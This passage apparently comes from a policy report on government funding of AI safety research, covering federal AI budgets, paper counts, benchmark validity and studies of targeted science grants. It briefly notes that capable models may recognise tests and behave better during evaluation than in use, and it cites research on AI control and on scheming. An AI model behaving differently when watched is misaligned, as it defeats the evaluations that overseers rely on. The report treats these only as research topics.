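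In 2016 the council's plan asked for research on attacks and on long-term safety in consecutive passages, but attached no money to either. When the council listed the agencies' new safety work in 2019, three research programmes dealt with attacks and none dealt with learning human values, confining advanced systems or keeping their goals stable. The first programme on its lists that comes close to those long-term problems is the NSF's 2023 call, which had private philanthropy as a partner. The lists leave out classified and small projects, so some work may be missing. Still, the difference between the two topics suggests that being in the plan was not enough to secure funding, since agencies first funded the one that already had clear definitions and an obvious military use.

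### What the budget totals show

In 2015 the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies, according to the 2016 plan. The more recent figures come from NITRD, which collects them from agencies each year:

| Fiscal year | Core AI ($ million) | AI work counted in other areas ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, actual | 1,914.2 | 1,207.7 | 3,121.9 |
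| 2024, enacted | 1,789.0 | 1,188.5 | 2,977.5 |
| 2025, requested | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 |

"Core AI" means research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. The middle column covers projects with another main subject, such as robotics or data management. The table leaves out supplemental funding of $84.7 million for 2023 and $35.7 million for 2024.

Spending in 2023 was 2.8 times the 2015 figure, but the two figures may not cover the same things, because NITRD created its AI category only for the 2020 budget request and the coverage has changed since then. GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) put the 2023 request at $1.8 billion, a figure that included new reporting from the Defense Department. ExecutiveGov's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* put the 2024 request at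 $3.1 billion. The 2024 figure is about 70% higher, but it matches NITRD's broader AI total, while the 2023 figure is close to NITRD's core AI figure for that year and probably covers only core AI.

In 2024, Congress provided $2.98 billion, less than the administration had requested and 4.6% less than agencies had spent the year before. Money for the NSF-led National AI Research Institutes, a network of university centres, fell more sharply, from $118.5 million to $69 million. The request for 2025, the first that officials drew up after the 2023 plan, was 11% above the 2024 total. But Congress funded most agencies that year by extending their previous budgets, so the increase may not have happened.

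These tables also record spending rather than direct it. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence Resources and Focus Areas* calls the supplement that contains them an analytical exercise. The tables come out late, too. The fiscal 2023 spending figures appeared in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), published in November 2024, almost 14 months after that fiscal year ended.

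Readers cannot tell from these totals how much agencies spend on safety research, or whether that amount has changed. NITRD divides AI spending into 12 areas, including robotics, education, electronics and cybersecurity, but has no area for safety. It counts research on how attackers might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as core AI, in the same column as machine vision and chips for neural networks, and puts general cybersecurity research in another column.

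The published figures are therefore consistent with very different amounts and trends in safety spending. The government spent $31 million on safety in 2023 if safety was 1% of the total, and $156 million if it was 5%. Safety spending could even have fallen while the AI budget nearly tripled, since a 3% share in 2015 would have been $33 million, slightly more than a 1% share in 2023.

Without this figure, analysts cannot tell whether Strategy 4 ever received more money because it was in a plan, what a publicly funded safety paper costs, or whether Congress's 2024 cut reduced safety funding. They also cannot compare federal spending with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in a year. If the government already spent $150 million a year on comparable work, another $10 million would matter much less than if it spent $5 million.

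Adding up the awards of programmes known to fund safety gives a rough figure at best, because general programmes also fund safety projects. The NSF's cybersecurity programme, for instance, supports work on deepfakes and on making AI systems invent fewer facts, alongside much research unrelated to AI. The headings in the progress report are also an unreliable guide to which projects concern safety. The report lists GARD, which exists to make models robust to attack, under shared datasets rather than safety.

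Publishing a figure for safety spending would be fairly easy. NITRD already describes its accounting as aligned with the strategies in the 2019 plan, so agencies could label each award with the strategy it mainly serves. Agencies would disagree about borderline cases, and some might relabel ordinary reliability work as safety to look responsive. Even a disputed figure would be more informative than the current tables if its definition were published.

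### The 2025 Action Plan and the budgets since

The second Trump administration decided to rewrite the 2023 plan. From April 29 to May 29, 2025, NITRD asked the public what the government should do over the next three to five years to keep the United States ahead in AI. It posted 332 responses as *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). In late June 2026, NITRD's list of publications still did not include a new plan.

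In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, robustness to attack and AI control (keeping a system from doing harm even if its developers cannot trust it). The NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would take part. It also wanted agencies to develop the science of evaluating AI, build places to test systems under realistic conditions, and hold a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in models. At least one of the recommendations has since led to a programme, AI Forge.

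The Action Plan's reason for this research was military and practical. Technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. Officials who are not worried about existential risk can accept this argument, so the funding may last longer. But agencies may favour research on reliability in known military tasks over research on failures that appear only in more capable systems.

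The recommendations are more specific than Strategy 4 in that they name DARPA as the lead agency for interpretability and control, so readers can later check what it did. But they specify no funding amounts, and their only timetable is for CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to discuss evaluations.

The administration wanted breakthroughs in interpretability, but the President proposed cutting the budget of the NSF, the main public funder of academic computer science, by 57%. For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, he asked Congress for $3.9 billion, down from about $9.06 billion. Congress refused, and in January 2026 it gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3% less than before. This protected the agency as a whole but did not guarantee any money for safety research, since the NSF chooses how to divide most of its research money among subjects.

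Congress has been more specific about funding at NIST. For 2024, it allowed the agency to spend up to $10 million on setting up the AI Safety Institute, but did not guarantee that amount. The institute's job was mainly to test models and write guidance, and research was only a part of it. Still, this is one of the few sums in the federal budget explicitly labeled "AI safety".

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. None of the three versions of Strategy 4 included anything like this. Unlike with most safety research, governments would be among the main users of these tools, so the work could be valuable even if no company had a commercial reason to adopt it.

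### British, European and Chinese plans

Other governments have made similar promises, some with numbers or dates. Britain's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took seriously the long-term risk from general AI whose aims do not match people's. As in the United States, the money came from a separate decision. In April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. The taskforce became the British AI Safety Institute later that year.

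The European Commission's 2018 *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* combined the aim of trustworthy AI with a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment over the following decade. The target covered AI in general, so it has the same weakness as the American totals, but it did give auditors something to check. In a 2024 special report on the EU's AI ambitions, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had increased spending on AI research from the EU budget. It also found that the Commission and national governments had coordinated poorly, and that the Commission did not systematically monitor how its AI investments performed. The auditors also criticised the arrangements for ensuring that the research results were used. They did not assess whether the research had made AI safer.

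In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council set a goal of being able to assess and control the safety of AI by 2025. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the goal could cover anything from unreliable software to threats against the state. The State Council set targets in yuan for the size of the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030, but gave no test or measure for safety. That makes it hard for anyone outside the Chinese government to judge whether the country met its 2025 safety goal.

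## Counting AI safety papers and tracing who paid for them

Federal budgets do not show how much agencies spend on AI safety, so published papers are the best available record of whether the field has grown. Counts of these papers show rapid growth, most of it after 2023. These counts provide much less information about who paid for the work, and nobody appears to have published a count of the safety papers that acknowledge a government grant.

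### Growth at the main machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their important work at peer-reviewed conferences. Three of the most prestigious are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, classified all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019.

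The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by subject based on their titles and abstracts. The safety category covers misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems. Truthfulness, fairness, and general reliability and explanation have separate categories, so a method for explaining a medical image classifier would probably not count as safety. In total, 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, were classified as safety.

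| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The yearly number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall, so safety's share rose 25-fold. The 25-fold figure depends heavily on the 2019 count of nine safety papers, since five more would have cut it to about 16-fold. The rise in share from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is more reliable.

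Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They put safety's share at 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts share many papers and both used DeepSeek models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

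Silva and Oduro also had a model from another company, Google's Gemma, repeat part of the work. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all. They agreed on 85% about whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count, but most papers at this stage passed, so two careless classifiers would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

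κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%, so the models did about half as well as they could have beyond chance. The exact totals are therefore soft, although errors of this kind are unlikely to have produced a thirteenfold rise in share.

### What the papers are about

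Both counts list each safety paper under one main topic. The table gives the larger topics and some of the small ones that matter most to people worried about catastrophic risks.

| Topic | LessWrong count, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 422 |
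| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people cannot easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| AI control | 9 | 2 |

The classifiers evidently divided papers between robustness and red-teaming differently, since the two topics together make up 25% of safety papers in each count. The counts are less certain for small topics. One has five times as many papers on dangerous capabilities as the other, so a change of a few papers means little.

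The mix of topics has shifted since 2019. In the LessWrong count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on testing for dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring models grew from almost nothing.

Control remains nearly absent, as do "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them), with five papers in the LessWrong count. This is partly because much safety research appears only in preprints, company reports and blog posts, which neither count covers. Even so, a funder looking for neglected topics would find several with far fewer papers than interpretability.

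### Who the papers credit

The LessWrong team also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for selected safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed link.

Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was credited in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the list of organisations presumed to have directed the work, with 48 papers.

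These organisations are linked to a shrinking share of safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The search missed some links, including an estimated 10% of affiliations, but errors of that size would not change that conclusion.

The other 804 papers also had funders. Universities pay professors, and governments pay for many of their students and computers. But the published results include no figure for the NSF, DARPA, IARPA or any foreign agency, so readers cannot tell from them whether public money supported a few dozen of those papers or most of them.

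The nearest substitute, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), covers AI research in general. It uses funding data that Scopus, a publications database, extracts mainly from acknowledgements. Across ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, 51% of papers credited a public or non-profit funder and 10% credited a company. At the two machine learning conferences in the sample, ICLR and ICML, the public and non-profit share was 36%.

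If safety papers had the same funding pattern, about 830 of the 2,300 would credit a public or non-profit source, six times as many as credit the three philanthropies above. This is a rough guess, because Gnewuch and Ruas did not separate governments from charities, their data end before most of the safety papers appeared, and safety researchers may rely more on private donors than other machine learning researchers do. Still, the estimate suggests that government support could be large without appearing in the LessWrong results.

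Grant databases do not fill the gap either. Trace, a database hosted by the funding platform Manifund, covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. The database records who received money and estimates amounts that are not public, but it does not connect grants to papers.

The missing count would take little work to produce, because the LessWrong team has already collected most of the papers. Someone would need to search them for the names of public agencies and their grant numbers, then publish the results with the list of agencies. This would establish how many papers had public grants, but not which of them would have existed without the grants.

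### The wider count from Georgetown

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a research centre at Georgetown University, has counted safety research in a much larger body of articles. ETO defines the field as research on making AI systems do their intended jobs under real-world conditions with few harmful side effects, and it includes review articles and analytical commentary. Its first count, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent clusters.

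ETO later extended the data by a year in *Still a drop in the bucket*:

| | First count, 2017–2022 | Update, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| Growth in yearly output | 315% | 312% |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | 2% |
| Articles with American authors | 40% | 30% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| Most-cited tenth: American authors | 58% | 44% |
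| Most-cited tenth: Chinese authors | 20% | 18% |

The fall in the American share from 40% to 30% is suspiciously large, because five of the six years are the same in both versions. If nothing else had changed, the American share of 2023 articles would have had to be about 15%. ETO probably changed its underlying data too, so the fall is poor evidence that American research declined.

The Chinese figures have a different weakness, since ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reports that ETO found safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. The missing articles may account for some of that gap. Semafor also notes that Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, had given over $100 million to the Georgetown centre that produced the figures.

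ETO's country shares are not a reliable way to estimate how many of the conference papers are American, because the two sources cover different sets of work. The LessWrong team found 215 safety papers at three conferences from 2019 to 2023, while ETO found about 45,000 articles over a period only one year longer. Most of ETO's articles appeared elsewhere, and many concern subjects that the LessWrong team put in other categories. American authors might write 30% of the wider literature but a much larger or smaller share of the conference papers on alignment.

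The two trends do not form one continuous series either. In ETO's data, safety research quadrupled but stayed at about 2% of AI research because the whole field was growing. The conference share rose most steeply in 2024, after ETO's data end. A chart combining the two would show a sudden boom where the definition changed.

How researchers define AI safety affects which papers they count, even when their sources are similar. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences using keywords and then a language model, and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. Silva and Oduro compared these results with their own and found close agreement on ethics papers. Silva and Oduro's safety category was narrower because Roytburg and Miller had included robustness and explainability.

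Choosing a definition is especially difficult when judging public funding. American agencies first paid for work on attacks, such as IARPA's TrojAI programme, and much of that research used ordinary image classifiers. A narrow definition centred on advanced systems may exclude this research, while ETO's definition would include it along with a lot of work that no safety programme paid for.

### What could explain the growth

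The timing of the national plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 fits the growth in safety papers poorly. Safety's share of conference papers was only 1% in 2022, six years after the first plan. It jumped in 2024, the year after the third, but researchers submitted that year's papers between about September 2023 and May 2024. An agency that acted on the plan in May 2023 would have had to design a programme, award grants and get results within a year. The NSF's safety call came out three months before the plan, which was also too late to fund many of these papers.

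OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the timing better. The share rose to 1.5% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024, about when one would expect if researchers first had to change topic and run new experiments. Chatbots also gave researchers failures that anyone could reproduce by typing a prompt, which would help explain the large number of red-teaming papers.

Some of this growth may come from reclassification, though. A 2020 paper on explaining the decisions of image classifiers would probably have counted under reliability, while a 2024 paper applying similar methods to a large language model could count as interpretability and therefore as safety. The shift to language models would therefore have added papers to the safety category even if nobody had become more worried about safety.

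Direct support from philanthropy cannot account for most of the increase. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers that the LessWrong team could check rose by 945, and papers linked to a safety organisation or funder made up only 145 of that increase. Earlier philanthropy may still have mattered a good deal. A grant that paid for a researcher's training in 2018 could have led to papers by that researcher's students in 2025, and the students would have had no reason to thank the donor.

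Companies probably had a similar indirect effect. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and compared five companies with six leading American universities. From January 2020 to March 2025, the universities produced 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, and the companies 383.

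However, the companies' papers received far more citations and increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing. Students who want jobs at these companies have an obvious reason to work on the same topics. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has matched yearly hiring to paper topics, and a paper's acknowledgements would not show that a student chose interpretability for career reasons.

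Eight yearly figures are too few to separate these explanations by timing. ChatGPT also made safety research more interesting to academics while giving officials, donors and companies reasons to pay for it. New grants could therefore have come before new papers even if the grants had no effect, because ChatGPT prompted both. A convincing test would need differences in funding that ChatGPT did not cause, such as those between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed it.

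### Whether more papers make AI safer

Even a perfect count of government-funded papers would not show whether the money made AI safer. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, which a newcomer to the field built using Anthropic's models to summarise them. The newcomer thought many of the papers, probably most, were not substantive, and blamed academic careers that reward novelty and citations. This is one person's impression, but the incentive is real, and grant-holders face it as much as other researchers do.

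Safety papers also tend to use the same kind of evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 94% relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. Fewer than 1% drew on systems in actual use, and 0.4% audited a system. How much these papers show about safety therefore depends largely on whether a better score means a safer model.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for the benchmarks of the time. It took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores and gave each model one capability score.

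They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. If there are *n* models, no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used as a measure of alignment, correlated with capability at 0.79. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, correlated at 0.62. A typical test of general ability would correlate with the combined score at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test.

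Ren and colleagues called the resulting danger "safetywashing", in which developers or researchers present gains in capability as progress on safety. A grant-holder could report a better alignment score every year just by repeating the test on newer models. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that people who create new safety benchmarks report how closely the scores correlate with capability.

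The study is a limited guide to current research. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward helpful answers, so their close correlation with capability is unsurprising and offers little evidence about tests for hidden aims. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation would not prove that a benchmark was good. The models tested, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, are also far weaker than those of 2026.

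More capable models have since made the problem harder, because they may be able to tell when someone is testing them. If so, a model could behave better in tests as it became more capable, but no better in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

That report is a better place than a conference to look for the effects of safety research, because Anthropic uses it to argue that its own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones and direct tests of alignment. A successful research programme should strengthen such arguments over time.

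Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Safety reached 8.3% of conference papers that same year. The higher rating does not show that the research failed, because the models were also becoming more capable. If research halved the chance that a model would misbehave while new abilities tripled the damage it could do, expected harm would still rise by half.

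In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

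METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Because Anthropic had the power and a reason to soften the criticism, the criticism that remained is more credible.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond people's ability to manage it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

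If limited capability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve, and safety will depend more on alignment training. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Alignment training is the second-largest topic in the LessWrong count, with 457 papers. A public funder would learn more from retesting some of those methods on newer models, in situations their inventors had not planned for, than from funding another new method.

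## Studies of whether targeted grants change what scientists do

Economists have compared scientists who won a grant with similar scientists whom the agency turned down, a comparison that paper counts don't provide. Most of these studies are in biomedicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records of who applied, how reviewers scored them and who won. Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for AI safety.

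### Winners and losers at the NIH

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied what happened when the NIH offered money for research on specific subjects. Most NIH grants fund projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children or treatments for opioid abuse. The NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each of these calls, according to Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*.

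The appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* attributes the calls to members of Congress, who ask for research on particular diseases, and to NIH staff, who try to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. The calls are a fair parallel to safety funding because officials often use them for subjects that too few scientists had chosen on their own.

Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because reviewers favour stronger proposals, and the people who write those would probably have published more anyway. Myers avoided this problem by using the way NIH awards its money. Panels organised by scientific subject score the proposals, but the money comes from institutes organised mostly by disease. Suppose two proposals get the same score, one on cancer and one on lung disease. If the cancer institute can afford one more grant and the lung institute cannot,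 only the cancer proposal wins, for a reason unrelated to its quality. Myers applied this method to 4,949 applications for targeted grants and 29,488 for open ones.

Winners of targeted grants published more than comparable applicants who were turned down, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. The NIH funds a project for at most five years before requiring a renewal. Many scientists therefore seem to have worked on the topic for about as long as they were funded.

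How much the fading matters depends on what the funder wants. Four years may be enough to build a dataset or a test that others keep using. A funder who wants a lasting community of researchers would have to keep paying, or hope that something else keeps the researchers on the topic. It is too early to tell whether researchers funded under the NSF's 2023 safety call will stay in the field.

Comparing winners with losers can understate a call's effect, because some losers may have moved towards the topic while writing their proposals and carried on after the rejection. Losing can also affect a career in unexpected ways, so rejected applicants are an imperfect guide to what scientists would have done without the programme. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won NIH funding with others who narrowly missed it. Those who missed it went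 on to write papers that were cited more on average, and the two groups received similar amounts from the NSF over the next ten years.

### Putting a price on a change of direction

Myers also wanted to know how much money it takes to make a scientist change topic, which required a measure of how far the scientist would have to move. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. It gives each topic *j* in a document *a* a weight:

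*w*(*j*, *a*) = *λ*(*j*, *a*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here *λ* is higher the more often the topic comes up in the document, and *f* is how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. The similarity of two documents is the sum, over all topics, of the two weights multiplied together:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

Myers scored each scientist's earlier papers for similarity to the text of each grant call. A shared mention of the Zika virus raised the score much more than a shared mention of cells.

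He then modelled the decision to apply. About 140,000 scientists could have responded to the calls, which gave him more than 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The average chance that a scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. In simplified form, the model is

P(apply) = *a* + *bS* + *cM* + *dN* + other factors

where *S* is similarity, *M* the money on offer and *N* the number of rivals the scientist expects. Leaving out *N* would make scientists look less interested in money than they are, because a richer call also attracts more competition. Nobody can observe what scientists expected, so Myers predicted everyone's chance of applying and, for each scientist, added up the chances of all the others. In one version of the model, this raised the estimated effect of money by 73%.

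In the model, if similarity falls by Δ*S*, the money must rise by (*b*/*c*)Δ*S* to keep the chance of applying the same. In the same version, *b* was 17.5 and *c* was 4.11, both in ten-thousandths per standard deviation, so a call one standard deviation further from a scientist's past work would need 4.3 standard deviations more money to be equally attractive. In other versions with the same scaling, this figure ranged from 3.2 to 5.6.

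Most interest came from people already close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is a common amount of change in his data. That is more than the NIH awards through any of its usual grants. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. The published article's abstract describes the amount only as "substantial". The $4 million is best treated as a rough estimate.

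These changes are smaller than they may sound. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same species, and one of average similarity would test a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The two possible projects differ by about one standard deviation in their similarity to the Zika study.

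Changing research topics is hard partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. The other reasons are specialised knowledge and personal taste. A scientist who has spent fifteen years on one virus knows which experiments fail, and loses much of that advantage by switching to another.

### Who applies for targeted grants

Targeted grants can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. In 2018 Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. By 2020 he was more favourable to targeted research, concluding that targeted calls may attract more productive applicants, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

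The extra cost was fairly low, with targeted grants about 8% larger than open ones in the same research area and year. Before applying, applicants for both kinds of grant had published an average of about 17 papers as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role. After the decision, applicants for targeted grants published an average of 10.3 such papers and applicants for open grants 9.0. These are raw averages that include applicants who were turned down, so they are only weak evidence of a difference in productivity. Winning either kind of grant had a similar effect on the prestige of the journals the scientists published in.

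Small differences in who applies could matter a lot if scientists vary widely in ability. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research money, and used the answers to infer how productive each professor expected to be. By this measure, professors at the 90th percentile of a broad field were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. The ratio fell to 29 within narrower fields and after other adjustments. These ratios depend on hypothetical choices and on professors' beliefs about themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues regard them as plausible upper bounds. Even if the true spread is far smaller, a safety agency might gain more by attracting one exceptional researcher than by nudging ten average ones toward safety work.

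Part of that benefit would come from other fields, which would lose the exceptional researcher. The benefit also depends on the call for proposals, because a topic that strong scientists find dull or badly framed could just as easily repel them.

### Changes in proposals and changes in papers

A call for proposals can also change how scientists describe their work more than it changes the work itself. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) looked for this by comparing funded projects with the resulting papers. The study used a text classifier to sort 26,510 EU and NIH projects into five levels, from basic biomedical research to health policy.

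The EU redesigns its research programme every seven years, and it wanted its health research to be closer to patients. In the 2008 to 2014 programme, its collaborative projects were spread fairly evenly across most types of health research. In the 2015 to 2021 programme, more than a third concerned health management and policy, 30% concerned diagnosis and screening, and fewer than 5% were basic biomedical research.

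The papers shifted in the same direction as the project descriptions, but by less. Basic biomedical research still made up a substantial share of the papers after it had almost disappeared from the descriptions.

The topic-based calls probably did change what the EU funded, because European health research as a whole had probably not shifted by itself. At the EU's European Research Council, which lets scientists choose their own topics, more than 80% of life science projects were basic biomedical research in both periods. The NIH's long-running collaborative schemes also changed little; in one, the share of basic research fell from 72% to 67%.

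It is unclear why the papers changed less. Applicants have an incentive to describe their projects in the funder's terms, while journals and colleagues reward other things. But a project on diagnosing a disease may also need laboratory work, and the laboratory results may be the easiest part to publish. Some of the gap could also come from the classifier, which agreed with experts on 82% of project descriptions and about 95% of papers. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues did not compare winners with rejected applicants either, so their evidence on cause is weaker than Myers's.

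Their result still gives reason not to judge a safety programme by its award abstracts alone. A team that makes medical image classifiers more reliable could call the work AI safety in a proposal and then publish the papers it had already planned. An evaluator should also read the papers, and preferably compare them with what the team wrote before the grant.

### Longer, larger and more open grants

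Funders can also change a grant's terms without changing its topic. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions to imagine winning a grant they could spend on any research. The amount varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible, from a list of five. Expanding ongoing projects was the most popular choice, at 61%, while 53% chose riskier projects and 33% chose work less related to what they were already doing.

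Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. A professor whose tenure decision is three years away may not be able to take on a risky seven-year project, even with seven years of funding. This is a problem for alignment research, which needs people to try approaches that may fail, because many of the people interested in it are early in their careers.

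Larger grants mostly made professors more likely to expand existing projects. Doubling the amount raised the share who would do so by about 1.8 percentage points. It also lowered the share who would try new directions by about 1.1 points, though this second result could be due to chance, given how many effects Myers and Tham tested. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% shifted the share making each choice by only one or two points.

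Professors might behave differently with real money, and only 3.3% of those invited completed the survey. The hypothetical grants also had no set topic, so the survey is not evidence against calls for proposals on a specific topic. But an agency that hopes to draw professors into alignment research with bigger unrestricted grants should expect most of them to expand their existing projects.

How narrowly a funder defines the task may matter more. The US Air Force gives research awards to small companies. In its conventional competitions, it asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition among 2,283 companies that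 had never won such an award.

Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the highest-ranked companies won awards. If there was money for ten awards, the companies ranked tenth and eleventh were probably similar, so a sharp difference in their later success is good evidence of the award's effect.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
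| Later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| Later patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

Openness itself seems to have mattered, beyond any effect of attracting different companies. The open competitions drew younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, but open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to the conventional programme. And when a conventional topic was worded more loosely, winning did lead to more patents. Rathje works for the Air Force, but the ranking method makes bias towards either programme unlikely.

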